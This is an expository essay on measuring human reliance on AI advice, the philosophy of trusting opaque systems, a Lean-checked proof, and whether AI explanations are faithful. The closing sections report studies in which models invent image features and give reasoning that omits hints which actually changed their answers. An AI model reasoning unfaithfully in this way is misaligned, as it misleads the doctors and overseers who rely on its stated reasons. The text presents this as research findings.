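Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by observing decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared the two. People who said they were more willing to rely on the AI did follow its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with it (a correlation of 0.425). People who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the system less, while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. These correlations do not show whether looking at the evidence made people warier or wary people chose to look at it.

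Trusting an AI more can both help and hurt people's judgment. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to correct their wrong answers when its advice was right, but also more likely to abandon right answers when its advice was wrong.

People's behaviour only partly shows whether their reliance is appropriate. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer after disagreeing, but neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions, which does not show whether people recognised wrong advice or just followed advice that was mostly right.

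### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that researchers now use widely. The user answers alone, sees the AI's answer and then decides whether to change her own. The measures cover only the cases in which one of the two was right at first and the other wrong:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the user switches to the AI's answer, among those where she was first wrong and the AI was right.
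- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the user keeps her own answer, among those where she was first right and the AI was wrong.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1. A user who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and a user who never changes her mind scores the reverse. Only a user who always distinguishes right advice from wrong scores 1 on both.

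The ratios leave out cases where the user and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the advice affected the final decision. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed took the older approach, which counts any final decision that matches a wrong output as overreliance, even if the user would have made the same mistake alone.

### An example with 100 photographs

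Suppose a doctor assesses 100 mole photographs, first alone and then with the classifier. She gets 70 right alone, and the classifier gets 80 right. The table shows how many she gets right in the end under three patterns of reliance.

| First answers | Photographs | AI reliance 0.75, self-reliance 0.40 | AI reliance 0.85, self-reliance 0.30 | Always follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
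| Only the AI right | 20 | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right in the end | 100 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

The calculation assumes that the doctor keeps her answer, right or wrong, whenever the classifier agrees with it. This is plausible but not certain, since she might have second thoughts even then.

With the first pattern, the doctor gets nine more photographs right than she did alone, but one fewer than the classifier would have got right without her. Schemmer and colleagues give the condition for doing better than the AI, on the same assumption that nothing changes when the two agree:

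relative self-reliance × cases where only the user was right > (1 − relative AI reliance) × cases where only the AI was right

The left side is the number of AI errors she corrects, and the right side is the number of pieces of good advice she rejects. Here she corrects 0.40 × 10 = 4 errors and rejects 0.25 × 20 = 5 pieces of good advice, so the left side is smaller by one.

With the second pattern, she follows the classifier more readily. Her relative AI reliance rises by 0.10 and her relative self-reliance falls by 0.10, so their sum is still 1.15. But there are twice as many photographs that only the classifier gets right as photographs that only she gets right, so she gains two right answers for the one she loses. Her total rises to 80, the same as the classifier's, which she could have achieved by following every output without looking at the moles. Accuracy can therefore rise because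 the doctor complies more, even if she gets no better at recognising wrong outputs.

To beat the classifier, she would have to get better at choosing when to follow it. If she raised her relative AI reliance to 0.85 and kept her relative self-reliance at 0.40, she would get 81 right. The most she could get right under these assumptions is 90.

The older way of counting gives an overreliance rate of 80% for the first pattern, because the doctor's final answer matches the classifier's wrong output in 16 of the 20 photographs it gets wrong. In 10 of those 16, however, she had already made the same mistake, so the classifier led her to change a right answer in only six.

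None of these counts reflects how much harm each error does. Suppose the 10 photographs that only the doctor gets right are melanomas the classifier labeled harmless, and the 20 that only the classifier gets right are harmless moles she would have referred. Moving from the first pattern to the second would then prevent two unneeded referrals but add one missed melanoma. This would raise her accuracy but almost certainly leave her patients worse off.

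### More reliance and better reliance

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) separates the quantity of reliance, how often people follow the AI, from its quality, how well they choose when to follow it. In one example, each decision has two possible answers and the AI is right 70% of the time. A user who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones would be right 50% of the time on average if she followed half of them, 58% if she followed 70%, and 70% if she followed them all. Following the AI more often raises her expected accuracy, but never above the AI's own.

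They also describe two hypothetical changes to such a system, each of which raises accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, users follow only 30% of the outputs instead of 50%, but every output they follow is correct. With the second, users follow 90% of the outputs, and every output they reject is correct, so they catch none of the system's errors. In a study that reported only accuracy, the two changes would look equally good.

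In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the researchers found no evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

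The two ratios can also mislead if researchers consider them separately. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw the AI's advice without an explanation had a relative self-reliance of about 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues interpret as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But their relative AI reliance was only about 30%. Participants therefore switched to the AI's answer about as often when they should have (30% of cases) as when they should not have (28%). They seem mostly to have kept their first answers regardless of the advice, and their accuracy hardly changed (55.5% before the advice, 53.9% after).

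*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing how people distinguish a signal from noise, to separate discernment from a general readiness to accept advice. Researchers convert the rates at which people accept right and wrong advice to units of a normal distribution, then subtract the second from the first. The result, d′, measures discernment and is zero when people accept both kinds of advice equally often.

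For the doctor with 100 photographs, the acceptance rates are 75% and 60% in the first pattern and 85% and 70% in the second. The gap is 15 percentage points in both, but d′ rises slightly, from 0.42 to 0.51, because the conversion gives more weight to differences near 0% or 100%. Her discernment therefore improved slightly by d′ but not by the gap, and with only 30 disagreements, chance could easily account for the rise. Her readiness to accept advice clearly increased, whether or not the rates are converted.

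### What laboratory studies can miss

Most of this evidence comes from people who do not do the job in question. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, seven simulated the AI instead of building one, and most examined one-off interactions. In the hotel-review experiment, participants earned an extra 12 cents for each right answer. A doctor has more expertise and far more at stake, but she also has other patients waiting, so it is hard to guess whether she would rely on the advice more or less appropriately than these participants did.

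Experiments also tend to show participants more AI errors than people would see in practice. The hotel-review AI was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that half its advice was wrong, which gave them enough errors to study. They did not tell participants how accurate the AI was. People who repeatedly get bad advice may become more suspicious than a doctor who sees an occasional error.

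Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's advice can change the outcome. The ratios require a process with two or more steps, which 20 of the 22 studies used. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already worked through a case may react differently to advice and may stick to their first answer, which could partly explain the low relative AI reliance in their experiment. Researchers can avoid this by showing the advice immediately, but then they don't know what each person would have decided alone. *Beyond AI advice* estimates those decisions for such studies from a separate group that received no advice.

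The sample instructions for the mole classifier happen to create a two-step process in the clinic, because the software hides the result until the doctor has recorded a provisional decision. If the software stored both the provisional and final decisions, the clinic could calculate the ratios from real patients. It would still need to know which moles were melanomas, which it would rarely learn for patients the doctor had sent home.

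Long experiments may produce some of the overreliance they measure. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues had 47 people match 50 short biographies to occupations with help from an AI, which made one wrong prediction in each block of five. Overreliance generally increased by about 1.5 percentage points per block, while the time people spent on each biography fell. Among people who did all 50 in one sitting without explanations, the fitted time per biography fell from about 24 seconds at the start to about 10 at the end.

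If fatigue were the cause, shorter sessions should have helped. Zhang and colleagues gave some participants only five biographies at a time, with at least an hour between sessions, but found no clear improvement. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so their annoyance may have offset any benefit from being less tired. People may instead come to trust an AI more over time however researchers present the tasks, and Zhang and colleagues leave the question open. The answer matters for applying these studies to medicine, because a dermatologist who reads a hundred photographs in a row works much more like the participants than a primary-care doctor who checks two moles a week.

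## When it is justified to rely on an output without understanding it

In the experiments, reliance counts as appropriate if the output turns out to be right. A doctor has to decide before she knows whether it is right, so she needs another basis for her decision. A good basis does not guarantee a good result, since even a well-tested classifier misses some melanomas. A doctor who follows an untested classifier may also be right by luck. Philosophers disagree about whether a doctor can have a good basis when nobody understands how the classifier reached its result.

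### What makes a process opaque

The usual definition of opacity comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know every element of it that matters for justifying the result. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. The mole classifier is opaque to the doctor partly because she never studied programming, which a course could remedy. But no course would enable her to follow its millions of multiplications, and the developers cannot follow them either.

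In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) distinguish two reasons a person may not know the steps of a computation. She may lack access to them, for example because the computer discards them faster than she can read them. Or she may have access but be unable to survey them, meaning she cannot check them all in the time she has. If the provider printed every calculation behind one "not suspicious" result, the doctor would have access to the steps but could not survey them. Publishing a system's code therefore does not necessarily make it less opaque to its users.

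### Depending on experts and depending on machines

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that it can be rational to rely on conclusions one cannot check. A patient can have good reason to believe a diagnosis if he has good reason to think that his doctor has good reason for it. Hardwig also claimed to believe many things without having any evidence for them. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007) agrees that people depend on experts in this way, but rejects the claim that they have no evidence for what they believe. Almassi's version seems to fit medicine better, since a doctor's training and record are indirect evidence for the diagnosis.

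When a patient relies on a dermatologist's judgment about a mole, the dermatologist can give reasons for it, such as the mole's irregular border, and a colleague can disagree. In a large research team, no member understands the whole project, but usually someone understands each part. Humphreys argues that the opacity of computer simulations comes from a very different source, calculations so fast and complex that no group of people can in practice reproduce or understand them, however they divide the work.

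The mole classifier involves both kinds of dependence. Nobody can fully explain to the doctor why it cleared this mole. But the people who tested it may have excellent reasons to think it is usually right, and the doctor can depend on the testers much as a patient depends on a dermatologist.

### The case for relying on reliability

The argument that such reasons are enough runs as follows:

1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.
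2. Testing and a track record can show that a process is reliable, even if nobody can follow its steps.
3. Testing and a track record show that this AI system is reliable for the question at hand.
4. Therefore a user can be justified in believing its output without understanding how the system produced it.

The first premise is the core of process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of justification. A reliable process tends to produce true beliefs but need not be infallible. Durán and Formanek quote Goldman's example of an espresso machine. A good machine and a bad one can both make a good cup today, but only the good one is likely to make another tomorrow.

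The same classifier can justify one belief and not another, because its reliability depends on which belief the user forms. In the sample test, the mole classifier cleared 3,060 moles, of which 20 were melanomas. A doctor who concluded that each cleared mole was harmless would have been right 99.3% of the time, compared with 95% if she had assumed that every mole in the test was harmless. If she had taken "suspicious" to mean that the patient had melanoma, she would usually have been wrong.

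For the second premise, Durán and Formanek propose computational reliabilism, a version of the theory for computer simulations that they think can extend to other uses of computers. They list four sources of evidence that a program is reliable:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly carries out the intended mathematics. Validation compares its results with the world. For the mole classifier, this would mean comparing its results with biopsies.
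- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether models built in different ways give the same result. Durán and Formanek's example compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represents individual people and another based on a network of populations.
- **A history of successes and failures.** A clinic could keep such a history by recording what happened to patients after each result.
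- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence on its own, because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

Robustness is easier to misread in classifiers than in epidemic models, because two classifiers trained on the same photographs may make the same mistakes.

The third premise is a factual claim about a particular product, and users often cannot check it because most of the FDA summaries that Lin and colleagues examined did not even report sensitivity.

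Even when all three premises hold, a justified belief in an output may not justify acting on it. A doctor may reasonably believe that a cleared mole is harmless and still refer the patient, because an unnecessary referral does little harm and a missed melanoma can be fatal.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Medicine offers a good precedent for relying on results without understanding them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they have long prescribed lithium to stabilise mood, although its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases, experience and trials gave doctors better grounds for prescribing the drug than theory could.

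Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers in another field gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them, but the people who took the supplements developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate than those who did not. A doctor who insisted on a convincing mechanism would have recommended these supplements more readily than lithium.

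On this view, choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it leads to avoidable deaths. Suppose a simpler mole classifier flagged 170 of the 200 melanomas in the sample test instead of 180, but doctors could follow its reasoning. Unless that understanding helped doctors catch at least ten of the melanomas it missed, patients would be worse off with the simpler tool. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers the charge that a preference for interpretable systems may be a "lethal prejudice" by arguing that clinicians may prefer such systems to more accurate opaque ones, which gives designers a reason to build them. This is a fair point, since an accurate tool helps nobody if doctors refuse to use it. But it is mainly a prediction about what doctors will accept, and it doesn't apply where they willingly use the opaque tool.

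Two differences weaken the comparison with drugs. A drug trial normally measures whether patients get better, while most tests of AI devices measure only whether the output is correct. An aspirin tablet also stays the same from year to year, while the provider of the mole classifier retrains it every January. The precedent therefore supports reliance on the few AI systems that have passed comparable trials.

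### Reliable beliefs without a reason

Two thought experiments challenge the first premise, that reliability is enough. In one, by the philosopher Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly implants a tiny device in the head of a Mr Truetemp. The device measures the temperature and gives him accurate beliefs about it. He accepts these beliefs without wondering where they come from and never checks a thermometer. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp does not know the temperature, although he is always right about it.

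Laurence BonJour imagines Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his power. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. BonJour argues that the belief is unjustified because, as far as Norman can tell, it is only a hunch.

A doctor could easily end up in the same position. Suppose she finds an unlabelled app on the clinic's tablet and starts following its results. The app happens to be an excellent mole classifier, but she would have followed it just as readily if it had given random answers, so her patients have been lucky.

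Standard reliabilism does not require a person to have any reason to think her method is reliable, which Durán and Formanek consider inadequate for science. They partly restore the JJ-principle, which holds that a method yields justified beliefs only if the method is itself justified. In the first step of their account, a researcher can know something by relying on a reliable program. In the second, if she thinks a procedure for checking the program is reliable, she must have reasons for thinking so. On a strict reading, Truetemp would still pass the first step. A doctor should have to pass both, because she decides on someone else's behalf and should be able to defend her choice of tool.

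Instructions for use can give a doctor the reason for relying on an output that Truetemp lacks. Once she has read how many melanomas the tool flagged in a test at clinics like hers, she has grounds for relying on it that she would not have for a random app. These grounds depend on the quality of the test and the honesty of the provider, which profits from a high figure, so an independent check strengthens them considerably. A doctor who has not read the instructions may still have indirect grounds, in Hardwig's sense, if she has good reason to think someone competent at the clinic has. If nobody there has read them, her position is much closer to Truetemp's than she probably realises.

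Each reason may need a further reason. For instance, the biopsy results in the test are only as reliable as the pathologists who read them. Durán and Formanek describe a chain of reliable processes and admit that they cannot say where it ends.

### Objections to relying on reliability alone

The test result describes thousands of moles, but the doctor has to decide about one. All evidence from trials has this limitation, and a patient who takes aspirin also relies on what happened to other people. But the doctor can rely on the test result only if she has no reason to think that the mole in front of her is unusual. The sample classifier's sensitivity of 90%, for example, does not apply to a blurred photograph. The underlying difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem, is that one result belongs to many groups of cases, each with its own error rate. Choosing the narrowest group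 does not always help, because it may contain too few cases for a useful rate, as with melanomas on dark skin in the sample test.

Conditions may also change after the test, for example when a clinic starts seeing older patients. The clinic can keep its justification up to date by testing again. But because missed melanomas take a long time to discover, it could go on relying on an out-of-date figure in good faith.

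The doctor must also answer to the patient. Bjerring and Busch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, argue that if AI systems become more accurate than doctors, doctors will have at least a provisional duty to align their verdicts with those of the systems, even without a meaningful understanding of how the systems work. A patient who asks why he is going home may then hear only that the tool is usually right. That answer has some value, and an honest doctor would have said roughly the same about aspirin for most of its history. The doctor can also tell him how often the tool misses a melanoma and what to watch for.

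But error rates alone do not determine what the patient should do. A patient whose sister died of melanoma might want the tool to flag moles even more readily than the provider chose. The doctor can discuss this with him without knowing how the classifier works, as long as she knows that somebody chose how readily it flags moles.

The most serious objection is that a user who doesn't understand an output cannot tell when it is an exception. One neural network, trained to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, rated those with asthma as being at lower risk than average. In the data, they did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. More testing on the same kind of data would not have exposed the problem, because the predictions were accurate.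 People noticed it because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

Defenders of reliability can fairly say that the tests measured deaths among patients who received the usual care, when the hospital needed to know who would be at risk without it. A trial of the actual decisions would probably have revealed the danger, but some patients might have died during it. People who knew medicine could recognize the danger without exposing patients to that risk. This is a strong reason to want users who understand the subject and what the output measures, but not a reason to require that they understand every calculation.

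In *Is There a Problem with Cognitive Outsourcing?*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2016) asks whether letting others think for us is a problem in itself, and judges this by how it affects our ability to acquire true beliefs. By that standard, a doctor can reasonably let the tool analyse the photograph. She should be more reluctant to rely on it to determine whether the tool suits this patient, because it cannot answer that question.

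### A proof that few people understand

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice almost always by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic.

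The next day, according to Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers certified the proof as correct. They confirmed that:

1. the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis;
2. the code compiles;
3. the code proves exactly that statement;
4. several independent checking programs accept every step.

The first check needs human judgement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives two lines of code that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The statement as written is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The Riemann hypothesis carried less risk of such an error because its formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had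 vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described the statement well before the proof existed.

Checking programs can also fail. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes a false "refutation" of another famous conjecture that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. A second, independent checker accepted it too. Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and its consistency proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. Compiler bugs could still cause errors, so the developers also produced a version in another programming language. The chain of justification has no absolute end here either, but a false proof would now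 have to get past several quite different programs.

Claude's search for the proof is opaque. The proof is also opaque in practice, because people can read any of its 17 million lines but cannot survey them all. Neither fact gives much reason to doubt the theorem, since the checkers examined the finished proof and did not depend on how Claude found it. Readability does not guarantee that a proof is correct, either. On the same day, a mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft within about eight hours.

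Most people who rely on the theorem have not run the checks, so they depend on those who did. Hardwig considered crediting such knowledge to a community instead of its members, according to *Group agency and epistemic dependency*. That idea does not suit this case well, because the mathematical community has not understood the proof either. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, independently confirmed both the original proof and a shortened version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's 265-page draft of a readable guide still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

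### What mathematicians want besides certainty

Many mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. In September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration on AI, which Tao (2026) posted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can grasp and build on. Until AI separated them, the two went together because nobody could write a very long logical proof without first seeing why the theorem was true.

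Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians already use theorems they have not fully digested. This is true, and it is enough for someone who only needs to know that the Riemann hypothesis holds. Many published results depend on the hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on them without reading its proof.

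The medallists' point concerns a different purpose and does not cast doubt on the theorem. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues something more directly relevant to users, that understanding and usefulness are inseparable because people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. For example, the pneumonia predictions accurately answered a question that the hospital should not have been asking.

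### Why most AI outputs have no such checker

Lean can check a proof because mathematicians can state exactly what would make it correct. But "This mole is harmless" is a claim about a patient's skin, and it can't be logically deduced from a photograph. To check it, a pathologist has to examine the tissue under a microscope, but the classifier is meant to help doctors decide which patients need that examination. A check that takes as much work as doing without the tool is useful for testing the tool, but not for routine use.

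Lean's verdict concerns one particular proof, while the doctor is left with statistics about other people's moles.

Software can check some everyday outputs only in part. It can confirm that a court decision cited in a brief exists, which would have caught the invented decisions in *Mata v. Avianca*, but this does not show that the decision supports the lawyer's argument. A program could also confirm that every drug in a summary appears in the referral letter, but it would struggle to tell whether the summary had left out something the doctor needed.

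A check also covers only what the checker examined. OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean proof of its September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Torres cites work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the two proofs do not correspond. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but someone who reads the written proof to learn why the theorem is true may be reading a different argument from the one that was checked.

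## What an explanation is and whether it is true of the system

An explanation on the doctor's screen can mislead her by giving a sensible reason that played no part in the classifier's "suspicious" result. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. Article 13 does not expressly require evidence of faithfulness, and the way to check for it depends on the kind of explanation.

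### Four kinds of explanation

| Kind | Question it answers | Example for the mole classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which parts of the input affected the result most? | A coloured overlay on the mole's ragged upper edge |
| Counterfactual | What change would have altered the result? | "With an even border, the result would have been 'not suspicious'." |
| Similar cases | Which earlier cases does the system treat as most like this one? | Three old photographs with their biopsy results, two of them melanomas |
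| Written reasons | What reasons can a language model offer for the result? | "Irregular border, several colours." |

A family denied financial aid by a system may be able to act on a counterfactual, but a patient can't make the border of his mole even. Similar cases let the doctor judge the likeness herself, and if the three old photographs look nothing like the mole, she has some reason to doubt the result. Written reasons are the easiest to read, but they often reflect the system's calculation least closely.

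Counterfactuals have the most exact definition. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) defines a counterfactual as the input x′ closest to the original input x that changes the system's output, so that f(x′) ≠ f(x). The definition depends on how one measures closeness. A photograph that differs slightly in every pixel might count as closer than one with a redrawn border, although a doctor could learn nothing from the pixel changes.

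### An overlay worked out by hand

According to the sample instructions, the mole classifier's overlay marks the parts of the photograph that change the score most when the software covers them. Researchers call this method occlusion. Suppose the classifier gives each photograph a score from 0 to 100 and returns "suspicious" at 40 or above. One photograph scores 80. The software divides it into quarters and then:

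1. covers one quarter with a patch of plain skin colour;
2. runs the classifier on the altered photograph;
3. subtracts the new score from 80;
4. uncovers that quarter and repeats the process with the next one;
5. colours each quarter more strongly the more its removal lowered the score.

| Covered quarter | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 60 | 20 |
| First dark blotch | 80 | 0 |
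| Second dark blotch | 80 | 0 |
| Pen mark beside the mole | 50 | 30 |

The strongest colour is on the pen mark, which gives the doctor a good reason to be wary of the result. Without the pen mark, the score is 50, which is still "suspicious", so she would be wrong to conclude that the mole would have passed if she had wiped off the ink. The smallest change that produces "not suspicious" is to cover both the pen mark and the border, which lowers the score to 30. She can see from the overlay which quarter matters most on its own, but she needs a counterfactual to learn what would have changed the result.

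The overlay also leaves both blotches uncoloured, although together they matter as much as the pen mark. This invented classifier adds 20 points for the border, 30 for the pen mark and 30 if it detects at least one dark blotch. When the software covers one blotch, the score stays at 80 because the classifier still detects the other. When it covers both, the score falls to 50. The numbers in the table are all correct, but they give the doctor the false impression that the classifier ignored the blotches.

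Shapley values, a technique from game theory, deal with this problem. The software covers the quarters one after another, in every possible order, and averages the drop each one causes. Whichever blotch it covers first causes no drop, and the other causes a drop of 30. Each blotch comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 15 points. The border keeps its 20 points and the pen mark keeps its 30, so the four values add up to 80.

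The drawback is the amount of computation. Four quarters have only 16 combinations of covered and uncovered, but a ten-by-ten grid has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, so in practice the software tries a sample and estimates the rest.

The colour of the patch also affects the overlay. The classifier might treat a black patch as another dark blotch, while a skin-coloured patch produces a mole with a missing corner, unlike anything in the training photographs. Two providers could therefore show different overlays for the same classifier and mole.

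### Faithful, correct, understandable and convincing

An explanation can be faithful to the system, correct about the world, understandable and convincing, but none of these guarantees another. "The pen mark added 30 points" is faithful to the classifier above, but a pen mark is not evidence of melanoma. A printout of every multiplication the classifier performs would also be faithful, but nobody could understand it. "This mole is dangerous because it is on the left arm" is understandable, but it is false and would convince few doctors.

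A reason can also be correct about the mole without being faithful. Suppose the score for another mole came entirely from a pen mark, but the explanation on the screen is "irregular border", and the border really is irregular. This combination is probably the most dangerous, because a doctor who looks at the mole will see that the description is true and become more confident in a score that came from the pen mark.

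A model's explanation of an image can be convincing even when nothing in the image supports it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, tested MedGemma-4B, a small medical model that takes images and writes text. In one example, it diagnosed a photograph of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and described a "pearly or waxy" lesion that was not there.

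The researchers then hid the main lesion in 200 images. The model still diagnosed 88% of them and declined to diagnose the other 12%. When the researchers told it to describe the visible features before deciding, it declined to diagnose 72%. This suggests that a provider can reduce the problem by changing the order of the task, although the model can still invent a description when it gives the description first.

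A model's stated reasons sometimes do not support its answer. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore et al., 2026) tested how four small open models classify breast X-rays on BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use in their reports. For one exam, the right answer was category 0, meaning the patient needed further imaging. InternVL3-8B chose category 0 but described a normal breast. MedGemma-4B also described a normal breast and chose category 1, a negative result, which matched its description but was wrong.

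Counting only right answers would favour InternVL3-8B here, while counting only sound reasoning would favour MedGemma-4B. Neither model's description is a good basis for sending a patient home. In one of the two sets of X-rays, each model gave a wrong answer that agreed with its wrong reasoning in 56% to 92% of the BI-RADS cases that the researchers could classify. A doctor therefore can't use agreement between the answer and the reasoning as a check on either.

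### Testing faithfulness

One way to test an overlay is to cover the parts it marks as most important and compare the drop in the score with the drop from covering other parts at random. In the worked example, covering the top two quarters lowers the score by 50, compared with an average of 30 for a random pair. The overlay passes even though it misses the blotches entirely, so this test can show that an overlay is partly correct but not that it is complete.

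A more basic check is to scramble the numbers that the system learned in training and draw the overlay again. If the overlay hardly changes, it can't be describing what the system learned. Adebayo and colleagues applied this check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and found that some widely used methods failed it. The maps from those methods mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture, which looks reasonable to a viewer whatever the system is doing.

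Researchers can test a language model's counterfactuals by running them on the model. Kalyvas and colleagues had ten open models classify texts, such as film reviews, and then edit each text as little as possible so that their own classification would change. They then gave each edited text back to the same model. If its classification changed, the counterfactual had correctly described the model's behaviour. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the success rate.

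Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing. The edits became smaller and more often changed words that people had marked as important, but they changed the classification less often. A provider that chose this version because its explanations looked more sensible would be choosing less faithful explanations.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a test of whether a model's written reasons are faithful. A model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and has to decide whether Jordan wanted to be helpful or to take the credit. Suppose it chooses "to be helpful". The researchers insert one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, and ask again. If the model now chooses "to take credit", the inserted word caused the change, and a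 faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

They repeat this with many questions and calculate the correlation between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. The correlation is 1 if the explanations mention every insertion that changed the answer and no others, and 0 if they mention both kinds equally often. A model therefore can't score well by mentioning every insertion.

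Cheah and colleagues trained two fairly small models by rewarding explanations that passed this test. The correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and the improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but much less well to a different kind of insertion. When the researchers trained models only to predict which insertions would change their answers, the models learned to do this fairly well but still did not mention those insertions in their explanations. This suggests that faithfulness is hard to get because a model can contain the relevant information without using it when it writes its reasons.

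### Why written reasons can miss the cause

A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the answer comes first, the model generates its reasons by continuing a text that already contains the answer. Training rewards reasons that resemble good human explanations or that people like, and usually nobody checks them against the calculation that produced the answer. MYCIN's explanations, by contrast, displayed the rules the program was using.

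The gap can be even wider if one system produces the result and another explains it. For example, the provider of the mole classifier could add a language model that receives only the photograph and the word "suspicious" and writes a line of explanation underneath. The language model would write what a dermatologist might write about such a mole. The explanation could be medically sound, but the language model would have no information about how the classifier reached its result.

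Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning can affect the answer, though it may not always do so. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers examined models' internal activity and found that the models had settled on an answer early but kept producing reasoning. The reasoning can also omit an influence. For example, a model might say a mole looks harmless because the doctor's question suggested it, but mention only the mole's even colour in its reasoning.

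### What recent tests of reasoning models found

To measure such omissions, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Researchers at Anthropic used this method in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

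Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in anywhere from 39.7% of cases (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Low rates are therefore not inevitable, but a user who has seen one model acknowledge hints cannot assume that another will.

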